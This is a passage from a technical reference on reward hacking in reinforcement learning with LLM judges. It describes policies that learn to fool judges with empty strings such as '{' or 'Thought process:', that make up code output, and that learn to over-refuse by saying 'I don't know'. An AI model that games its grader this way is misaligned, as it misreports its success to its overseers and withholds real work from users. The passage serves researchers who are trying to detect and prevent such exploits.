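Most of the judges above date from 2024 or 2025. Lyu and colleagues also tested two models released in 2026, again without the question and with one string for each of 14 patterns (the 13 types plus "Thought process:"). They turned off the long reasoning that Qwen3.6 can produce before it answers.

| String | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "{" | 84.7% | 0% |
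| "Thought process:" | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| False system message | 0.6% | 0% |
| "True" | 0% | 0.4% |
| Each of the other ten | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3.8-27B was wrong on only nine of the 6,594 combinations of string and problem, so it is about as robust as xVerify. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B looks nearly as good on every string except "{", which it accepted on about 399 of the 471 problems. A test without that string would have passed the model as safe. Its average false-positive rate over the 14 strings is only 6%, lower than General-Verifier's average over the 13 patterns, but a policy that learned to write "{" would earn a reward on most problems.

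Some newer judges still have this weakness, while others are largely free of it, at least for the strings tested. It is unclear from these results whether the improvement in Qwen3.8-27B would hold with a prompt that includes the question, the condition under which Qwen2.5-72B failed. None of these studies tested a commercial model released in 2026. The most recent commercial model with published master-key rates is Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025. It accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time, which is a reason to test its successors before relying on them.

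## How a policy in training comes to exploit its judge

A judge that accepts "{" does no harm until a policy writes "{" often enough to be rewarded for it. In two training runs from 2025, policies reached that point with very different judges. Experiments from 2026 tested whether a developer can predict, before training, which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first.

### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

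Zhao and colleagues began studying master keys after one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy wrote four responses to each question. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, with normalised rewards and a small penalty for moving far from the starting model.

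During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model despite the penalty. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. On 94.26% of them it wrote only "Thought Process:", and on another 3% it wrote only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen such openers made up 99.24% of the responses, so at most 38 responses can have contained an answer, but the judge put the policy's accuracy at about 90%.

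All 13 openers are phrases that a model might write at the start of a genuine solution, so the policy only had to stop early rather than discover a strange string. The prompt may also have helped. Zhao and colleagues told a model to "give your thought process" in another test, and if the training prompt contained a similar instruction, the winning phrase would have been common from the beginning.

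This is a single run, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why it collapsed when another run they compare it with did not. It still shows that a large general-purpose judge can fail this badly, and that the failure doesn't depend on GRPO.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, to try to improve it. They collected a 32-billion-parameter model's responses to 1,000 questions, had the small model judge them, and kept only the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, which left about 20,000 examples. The responses were a capable model's attempts at a solution, so the examples probably included few or no lone symbols for the judge to reject.

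Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with a hybrid checker that applied Math-Verify first and sent every answer it rejected to the fine-tuned judge. To detect exploitation, they also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions sampled at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's grades closely matched the checker's for about 450 steps. Then the reward from the checker surged, while GPT-4o's grade eventually fell steeply and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. Math-Verify did not prevent this because the judge could still accept answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

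The same thing happened on two other training sets. The scores in the table are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the first two sets, and results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the third.

| Training set | Rewards diverge from | Score before training | Trained with rules only | Trained with the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | About step 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
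| Skywork-OR1 | About step 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | About step 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage. On the science questions, the policy gained nothing from training.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case the reference was 2039191 and the response was gibberish. The judge began its reasoning by copying the gibberish, stopped, and labeled the two answers mathematically equivalent.

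Tests on ordinary responses did not predict this. The next table compares the results of those tests with the outcome on DeepscaleR. Recall and precision are for responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, and the fourth column is the average acceptance rate for the 13 types of worthless answer described earlier.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Worthless answers accepted | Did the policy exploit it? |
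|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 49% | 68% | 12.3% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, fine-tuned | 62% | 73% | 18.8% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 86% | 90% | 7.7% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 90% | 0.4% | No |

Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate, but only the fine-tuned version failed in training. General-Verifier and xVerify-3B were more accurate than that version and also safer in training, so high accuracy is not itself a danger. With xVerify-3B, the reward never exceeded GPT-4o's grade by more than 0.4 percentage points. But accuracy on ordinary responses does not measure safety in training, and a developer who chose between the two small models by accuracy would have picked the one that failed.

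The fine-tuned judge saw the question and the untrained one did not, so the prompt may account for part of the difference between them. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question makes some judges accept far more empty answers.

The acceptance rates don't fully explain the outcome either. The untrained judge accepted random characters on 20.8% of problems, about twice the fine-tuned judge's 10.6%, yet the policy used them only against the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained judge. A more specific explanation would have to include how often the policy wrote each kind of answer.

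### Exposure

An update can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the pattern's propensity, which is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow it, by the judge's false positive rate (FPR) for it. With the number of responses per step, this gives the pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × FPR

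A pattern's exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses with that pattern per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predict that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 responses per step and Qwen2.5-7B was the judge. Two patterns were competing:

| | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 2.46% | 0.66% |
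| Expected per step, of 256 responses | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| FPR | 69% | 86% |
| Exposure | 4.3 | 1.5 |

The judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate than "{", so a test of the judge alone would make "Thought process:" look more dangerous. But the policy writes "{" almost four times as often, so "{" earns about three times as many rewards per step. The policy did exploit "{" first, at step 40.

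### Testing the prediction with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with integer answers. On its own, the model gave worthless answers matching any of their 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded only about one every 36 steps.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. They then measured the propensities by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems.

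The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and the three starting policies. The judges were Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, its untrained version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and xVerify-0.5B.
- Nine runs used three further judges on hard problems: General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.
- Three control runs used policies without planted patterns.

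Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns and in none of the controls.

| Score recorded before training | Named the first exploited pattern, of 12 runs | Separation of exploited from other patterns |
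|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary responses | – | 0.379 |

The last column, which covers the first group of 24 runs, gives the probability that an exploited pattern has a higher risk score than one the policy didn't exploit. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For accuracy, less accurate judges count as riskier, so a value below 0.5 means the policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. With four judges, that tendency could easily be due to chance.

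False positive rate (FPR) alone predicts whether a policy will exploit a pattern at all almost as well as exposure does. It does worse mainly at predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first. This result may understate how much propensity matters in practice, because the planted doses differed by a factor of about 13 at most. Without planting, some patterns could easily be a thousand times more common than others.

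The experiment also better explains Huang and colleagues' result. Both of their judges graded the same starting policies here, so only the judge differed. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the untrained judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the untrained judge in one run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure to that judge was high. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary responses, at 97.9% against 93.3%. However, Lyu and colleagues kept the judges' original prompts, so still only one of the judges was given the question.

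The 12 runs all started from the same three policies, in which worthless strings had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six additional runs used new starting policies with only two planted patterns each, at 3–3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs on which exposure disagreed with FPR or with propensity. One of these six was the run with "{" and "Thought process:". In another, the policy wrote fake system messages more often than unsupported claims to be correct (1.9% against 1.4% of responses), but the judge accepted the claims three times as often, and the policy exploited the claims first. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in four of them, and propensity alone in the other two.

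Exposure also gives a rough idea of timing. Before a policy first exploited a pattern, it had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it, and the step at which this happened was approximately

step ≈ 280 ÷ exposure

The exact formula gives step 62 for "{" in the worked example, with a 90% range of 33 to 117. The actual step was 40. All six additional runs were faster than the formula's central estimate, but within its range. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, or about 0.75% of responses. That limit may be lower in longer training, since every run stopped at step 300.

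### Why hard questions matter

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the policy never came to exploit any patterns, even those with an exposure as high as 9.4. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited a pattern only on the hard problems, and in none did it exploit one only on the easy problems.

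The explanation lies in how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, which makes the mean reward q. There are 8q accepted responses, each 1 − q above the mean, and 8(1 − q) rejected ones, each q below it. The squared differences add up to

8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q)

Dividing by seven, as is usual for a sample, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. An accepted response then has the advantage

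(1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q) ÷ 7) = √(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q))

(The table of advantages near the beginning of this reference divides by eight instead, which makes its values about 7% larger.) If the judge accepts only one response in the group, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and the advantage is about 0.5. The same worthless answer therefore gets an advantage almost five times as large when the judge rejects every other response in the group.

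In the first ten steps of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the three judges other than xVerify accepted 19–23% of responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. At those rates, an accepted response has an advantage of 1.7–2.0 on hard problems and 0.7–0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so the difference in advantage comes from how many other responses in the group are accepted. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, would reduce the ratio between the two advantages only slightly, with values of about 0.8 and 0.35.

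A worthless answer also costs the policy something whenever the judge rejects it. It earns the positive advantage with a probability equal to the FPR and a negative one otherwise, and on average this comes to an amount proportional to

(FPR − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's typical response. For a pattern with an FPR of 69%, the expression is about 1.2 on hard problems, where q is 21%, and about 0.1 on easy problems, where q is 64%. On the easy problems, the pattern would barely spread even if the policy wrote it often. Multiplying the expression by propensity gives a score that separated exploited patterns from others better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), mostly because it doesn't raise false alarms on easy problems.

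*Checking the Checkers* found much the same relationship in an earlier experiment with deliberately faulty checkers. The damage from a planted flaw tracked its initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave, and policies did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

The two sets of problems differed in source as well as difficulty, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source. But the measured advantages differed by about as much on DeepscaleR problems alone, so difficulty is the likelier cause. If so, a developer who selects problems that the policy mostly fails, because it can learn the most from them, also increases the advantage that each accepted exploit receives.

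### Why a second pattern can take over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only what the policy exploits first. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the policy began to exploit "{" first and "Thought process:" ten steps later. By the end of training, it had entirely replaced "{" with "Thought process:".

This follows from the condition that a pattern's FPR must exceed q. At the start, q was about 21%, and both patterns' FPRs were well above it. Once most responses in a group are "{", q approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts that string. The table applies the expression above to this later stage.

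| Response | Acceptance rate | Average advantage when q is 69% |
|---|---|---|
| "{" | 69% | 0 |
| "Thought process:" | 86% | +0.4 |
| A genuine attempt at a hard problem | About 21% | −1.0 |

The policy no longer gains anything from another "{", but it does from "Thought process:". A genuine attempt now does badly on average, because the policy is usually wrong on these problems. A correct answer would still earn more than either string, but the policy can't produce one reliably. This may be why policies that reach this stage rarely recover on their own.

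In six runs, Lyu and colleagues saw the policy later switch patterns, and each time the new pattern had the higher FPR. A pattern could take over only if it still appeared in the policy's responses. In one run, the pattern with the higher FPR had already disappeared, so the first pattern remained.

The string that dominates at the end of a run may therefore differ from the one the policy exploited first. Zhao and colleagues counted openers only after training, so "Thought Process:" may have replaced an earlier one. Their judge probably accepted "Solution" more often than "Thought Process:". Across their five test sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on an average of 82% of questions and "Thought process:" on 79%. "Solution" was not among the 13 openers in the final count, perhaps because the policy seldom wrote it on its own.

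A developer who blocks one pattern can expect the policy to find another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy moved to another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while FPR predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system message, but the judge accepted that message on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the policy's responses in general, so it offered almost no advantage.

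### Errors that many questions share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied exploitation in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Their policy, a model with about 100,000 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions by choosing among 100 possible answers. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer.

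When each question had its own wrong answer, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell during training from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 questions shared a single wrong answer, the share averaged 16% at the end of training, and accuracy reached 84%. That average depends heavily on one of the ten runs, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, however, the share rose steeply in all ten runs.

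The effect arises because all questions train the same parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one question, that answer becomes more likely on every question, and each rejection makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each question its own set of parameters, it no longer mattered how many questions shared the error. A string such as "{", which some judges accept on most questions, is close to the worst case. If a judge mistakes 17 for 18 on one problem, its rejections of 17 on many other problems counteract the error.

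Li, Pandey and Chen report that the false positive rate predicts exploitation poorly. The apparent conflict with Lyu and colleagues arises because the two papers define the term differently. Li, Pandey and Chen mean the share of all wrong answers to a question that the checker accepts. Lyu and colleagues mean the share of questions on which the judge accepts one particular string, which Li, Pandey and Chen call universality and consider the more important factor. The two papers also give nearly the same approximate condition for a wrong answer to gain on the correct one. The share of questions on which the judge accepts the wrong answer, weighted by how often the policy gives that answer to each question, must exceed the policy's overall acceptance rate.

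The number of errors a developer fixes is therefore a poor measure of progress. In the multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. The better repairs targeted mistakes that the policy made on many questions.

### Larger policies and unplanted patterns

Exposure correctly predicted which planted pattern would emerge first in every test except one of the four runs with a blocked pattern. All the evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with integer answers. The patterns were planted by fine-tuning because they were otherwise too rare. Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did not plant any patterns, but they did not measure how often their starting policies wrote openers or braces, so nobody can check whether exposure would have predicted their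 results.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes a study in which policies discovered a judge's weakness, with nothing planted, in five of ten runs on the MATH dataset. Most of those policies ended up giving empty responses, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps.

Batch size may partly explain why such rare patterns can take hold. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' policy. If it had written worthless answers at the same natural rate as Lyu and colleagues' policy, about one in 9,200 responses, it would have produced roughly one per step instead of one every 36 steps. Each response also counts for less in a larger batch, so the exposure of 1.92 that separated safe from exploited patterns probably doesn't carry over to other batch sizes, though the order of the patterns should, because the number of responses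 per step is the same for all of them.

Some judges with known errors do no harm in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against several deliberately weakened checkers on a task where a program could also grade every response exactly. Some of the checkers, including a language-model judge, were harmless because their errors did not make a worse response score higher than a better one.

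Larger policies may also find exploits that no one has documented. Lyu and colleagues could calculate exposure for 14 patterns because earlier papers had published them. The template code that fooled the ARE verifier grew more complex during training, so its final form was probably absent from the starting policy's responses. Its measured propensity, and therefore its exposure, would have been zero.

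## How much judge error training tolerates

The accuracy a judge needs before a developer trains on its verdicts depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. Random errors occur with one fixed probability for all wrong responses and another for all correct ones. Systematic errors depend on the question or the response's content, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

### Why random errors only weaken the signal

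Suppose a policy answers a share c of questions correctly. Correct responses earn a reward with a probability equal to the judge's recall, and wrong ones with a probability equal to its false positive rate (FPR):

expected reward = recall × c + FPR × (1 − c) = FPR + (recall − FPR) × c

With a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8c, where c is the fraction of the policy's answers that are right. A policy that is right 30% of the time gets 0.34 on average, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.58. The better policy still gets more reward, but the difference is 0.24 instead of the 0.30 it would be with a perfect judge.

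The difference between recall and FPR is called Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how it enters GRPO. If the judge accepts a share a of the responses to a question, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

(recall − FPR) ÷ √(a(1 − a))

| Correct responses | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with recall 0.9 and FPR 0.1 | Signal left |
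|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.75 | 76% |
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.31 | 50% |

In the last row, about two thirds of the accepted responses are wrong. Training still makes correct responses more likely relative to wrong ones, because the judge rejects any given wrong response nine times out of ten.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect judge, provided that the judge's recall exceeds its FPR and the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. If the two rates are equal, the policy learns nothing, and if the FPR is higher, it gets worse. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on Python tasks with artificial errors in the verdicts, went from improving to getting worse at the predicted point. The theory also predicts that random false rejections slow the last stage of learning more than random false acceptances do. The remaining error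 shrinks in proportion to 1/t when there are false rejections, where t is training time, and in proportion to 1/t² when there are only false acceptances.

A developer who knows the judge's false positive rate (FPR) and recall can rescale the reward to (reward − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR). With an FPR of 0.1 and a recall of 0.9, this turns 1 into 1.125 and 0 into −0.125. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* points out that GRPO's normalisation cancels any such rescaling, so the corrected values have to replace the normalised advantages.

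### What random errors cost in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, using unit tests for the reward. Each time a problem came up, the researchers inverted the test results for all its responses together, with a fixed probability. With no errors, the policy scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems, where 1 means passing every test. The loss stayed within one point up to an error rate of 20% and was about two points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at a 20% error rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

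Inverting every grade in a group is also a mild form of error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if 20% of groups are inverted, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size (0.8 − 0.2). A judge is more likely to misgrade single responses than to invert a whole group. The next table compares the two kinds of error at a rate of 10%.

| Errors | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
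|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Whole groups inverted | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Single responses inverted | 0.863 | 0.835 |

Errors on single responses lowered scores by two to five points, even at half the error rate that seemed nearly harmless when errors affected whole groups. The last row is based on two runs for Qwen3 and one for GLM4.

Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as judges, which read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the reward came from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges had a recall above 90%, so recall did not indicate that training with the smaller one would give worse results.

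### When the policy can find the errors

An FPR of 10% can mean that the judge accepts each wrong response with probability 0.1, or that it always accepts the same tenth of wrong responses and always rejects the rest. The expected reward is the same at first, but in the second case the policy can move towards the responses that always pass. If all its wrong responses become that kind, the FPR reaches 100%. With a recall of 0.9, Youden's index then falls from 0.8 to −0.1, and further training favours wrong responses over right ones.

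*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) deliberately added errors of both kinds to an exact checker, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Without the added errors, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
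| Rejects correct answers that use a common typesetting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

When the checker accepted close answers, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from. The trigger words "Certainly" and "python" also guaranteed a reward. The policy put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, but to use "python" it wrote code and then made up the output.

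Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with a range of three-word phrases. Before training, they measured whether responses with a phrase were more or less accurate than responses without it. Rewarding a common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rewarding a common phrase associated with right answers usually led to a stall. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly died out.

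A checker with a lower FPR can still produce a less accurate policy. When the checker accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version. The policies still ended up less accurate, probably because the errors pushed them in one direction. Using the exact checker every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but the collapsing run needed it every second step.

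### Two views of false positives

Some 2026 papers suggest that training is robust to false positives. Plesner and colleagues and Rad and colleagues support this for random errors, and Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* supports it for errors that recur every time. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task), which always pass certain wrong programs, or about 105 extra tests per task. After 400 steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than the same model trained on the extra tests, with an upper bound of 0.75, although the original tests had inflated its reward by 8.4 points. The share of false positives did not grow during training in any of the three models, and the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training.

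There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. At the exact optimum of such training, every accepted response to a question becomes more likely by the same factor. If 20% of the starting model's responses are correct and 5% are wrong but accepted, the ratio stays at four to one, so even a policy that learns to write only accepted responses will be wrong 20% of the time.

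The other view is that training amplifies false positives, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments and in the runs where policies learned to write "{" or "Thought Process:". Li, Pandey and Chen try to reconcile the two views by pointing to how many questions share an error, which affected how far a wrong answer spread in their multiplication task. Amplification began when about 27% of questions shared the same accepted error under GRPO, compared with about 7% under plain gradient descent.

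These thresholds also depend on where the policy makes the mistake. In a variant where the starting policy gave the wrong answer about equally often on every question, training at the standard learning rate suppressed that answer even when the judge accepted it on half of the questions. When the judge accepted it on only one question, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it preserved the initial mix of right and wrong answers.

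On this account, Zhang saw no amplification because each weak test suite accepts different wrong programs. Li, Pandey and Chen contrast this with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, where the exploit, editing the test file, works on any task. The explanation also fits the evidence on judges that accept "{". But Li, Pandey and Chen call it a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how many questions shared each error in the larger studies.

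Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when growing false positives begin to reduce accuracy. They assume a fixed checker that accepts all correct responses. If it accepts a share a of responses, and a share h of those are wrong, the policy's accuracy is a(1 − h). Reward rises while accuracy falls when

a × growth of h > (1 − h) × growth of a

If the judge accepts 50% of responses (a) and 20% of those are wrong (h), accuracy is 40%. If a then rises to 55%, accuracy falls below 40% once h exceeds about 27%. An increase in h can cause further increases, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. This growth can stop if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour correct responses over accepted errors.

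Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record if the checker's verdicts are its only information about correctness. A run in which every accepted response is correct can have exactly the same responses, rewards and updates as a run in which some are wrong. Detecting accepted errors therefore requires correctness labels from another source.

### Judges that overrate and judges that underrate

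*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares the two directions of error. In its task, the policy explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program computes which of the request's ten features determined the outcome. Before training, the policy scored 0.731 on a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation. Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs.

| Flaw in the checker | Tends to | True score after training |
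|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones suffice | Overrate | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the needed features are there | Overrate | 0.692 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | Overrate | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 5% | Underrate | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | Underrate | 0.678, 0.648 |
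| Applies the access rules with one rule missing | Underrate | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read off the cited features | Underrate slightly | 0.865 |

In the second row, the policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the flawed checker gave the padded explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The 15% misreading rate looks far more harmful here than Plesner and colleagues' results suggest, but it applies to each feature, so with ten features it affects about 80% of responses.

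The harm depended mostly on how often a checker scored the worse of two explanations higher. At the same rate of these reversals, checkers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A second implementation also found that overrating did more damage, but the damage from padding fell from 0.218 to between 0.017 and 0.096, so the ratio is too uncertain to use in planning.

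Errors are less likely to be harmless in a judge that answers only yes or no than in the checker with a missing rule, which nearly always ranked explanations correctly. If a yes-or-no judge rejects a correct response, that response gets the same reward as the wrong ones.

### What wrong rejections teach

When a judge consistently rejects one form of correct answer, the policy can learn to use another. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, with a checker that rejected every correct answer in English. Learning was slow at first because almost no answers earned a reward. Qwen then switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models got better at arithmetic but also picked up these unwanted habits.

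The policy can't escape this way if the judge doubts a whole topic, and it may give up on the topic if abstaining earns something. In Yue and Vance's experiments, "I don't know" earned 0.5. From the formula for expected reward, answering then pays only if

chance of being right > (0.5 − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR)

With a recall of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the threshold for answering is 50%, the same as with a perfect judge. But if recall on a topic is below 50%, the policy expects less reward from answering than from refusing, however certain it is. At their strictest setting, the judges without a reference accepted 13–45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. Policies trained with these judges refused most questions about the capitals of former states but few about those of present-day states.

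To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts on 750 training questions and changed only those on twelve correct answers about former states. When the copied judge was about as lenient as the answer key and accepted all twelve, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5% of new questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before training. When the judge rejected all twelve, the model refused 90%. With a stricter judge, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The trained models could still produce most of the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in models trained with a strict judge, the models answered 94% of the refused questions correctly. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges made the same errors.

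Scattered rejections of correct answers can also teach a model to abstain. On NQ-open, a set of questions with short answers, an answer key based on string matching rejected 37–39% of correct answers across all topics. If the key accepts about 62% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the policy must be about 81% sure of an answer before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. After training with this key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen2.5-7B runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything. A judge given the reference raised Llama's score from 59.8 to 65.1, but one of two Qwen runs with this judge still ended the same way.

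These refusals depend on the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earned nothing, a judge that tended to reject answers on a topic would presumably leave the policy with little to learn from on that topic.

### Which judges saw a reference

Most of these results come from programs with known errors, and only one of the judges did the job of an equivalence judge.

| Study | Size of policy | Source of reward | Did a judge see a reference? |
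|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 3 billion | Program with random errors | No judge |
| Plesner and colleagues | 4–9 billion | Tests with random errors, or one of two judges | Both saw the tests |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | Exact checker with planted errors | No judge |
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | Incomplete tests | No judge |
| Li, Pandey and Chen | About 100,000 | Program with planted errors | No judge |
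| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Up to 4 billion | Weakened checkers | The model read off the features and a program compared them |
| Yue and Vance | 7–8 billion | Answer keys and judges | One did, the others did not |

The tolerance for 20% error therefore doesn't carry over directly to an equivalence judge. In the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, the policies learned to exploit the judges even though the judges had references.

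### The error profile to aim for

Overall accuracy can favour the wrong judge, as with these two invented ones:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 88% |
| FPR on ordinary wrong answers | 2% | 8% |
| Acceptance of "{" | 70% | 0% |
| Lowest recall on any topic | 45% | 84% |

Judge A has the higher Youden's index, 0.93 against 0.80, but judge B is the safer choice. Judge B's errors will slow training and may lower the policy's score by a few points, as errors on single responses did for Plesner and colleagues. Under judge A, a policy that sometimes writes "{" could learn to write little else, depending on the string's exposure (how many false rewards it receives per step). If abstaining earns half the reward, the policy may also stop answering questions on judge A's weakest topic.

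*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends leaning towards rejection when a developer has to choose. This is sound advice for kinds of response that are never right, such as a lone symbol, but riskier as a general policy. The same paper cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which random rejections did more damage than random acceptances, and Yue and Vance's judges caused the most refusals at their strictest setting. A developer should reject the kinds of response known to be never right and otherwise keep recall high on every topic and answer type.

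## Making the judge reject empty answers

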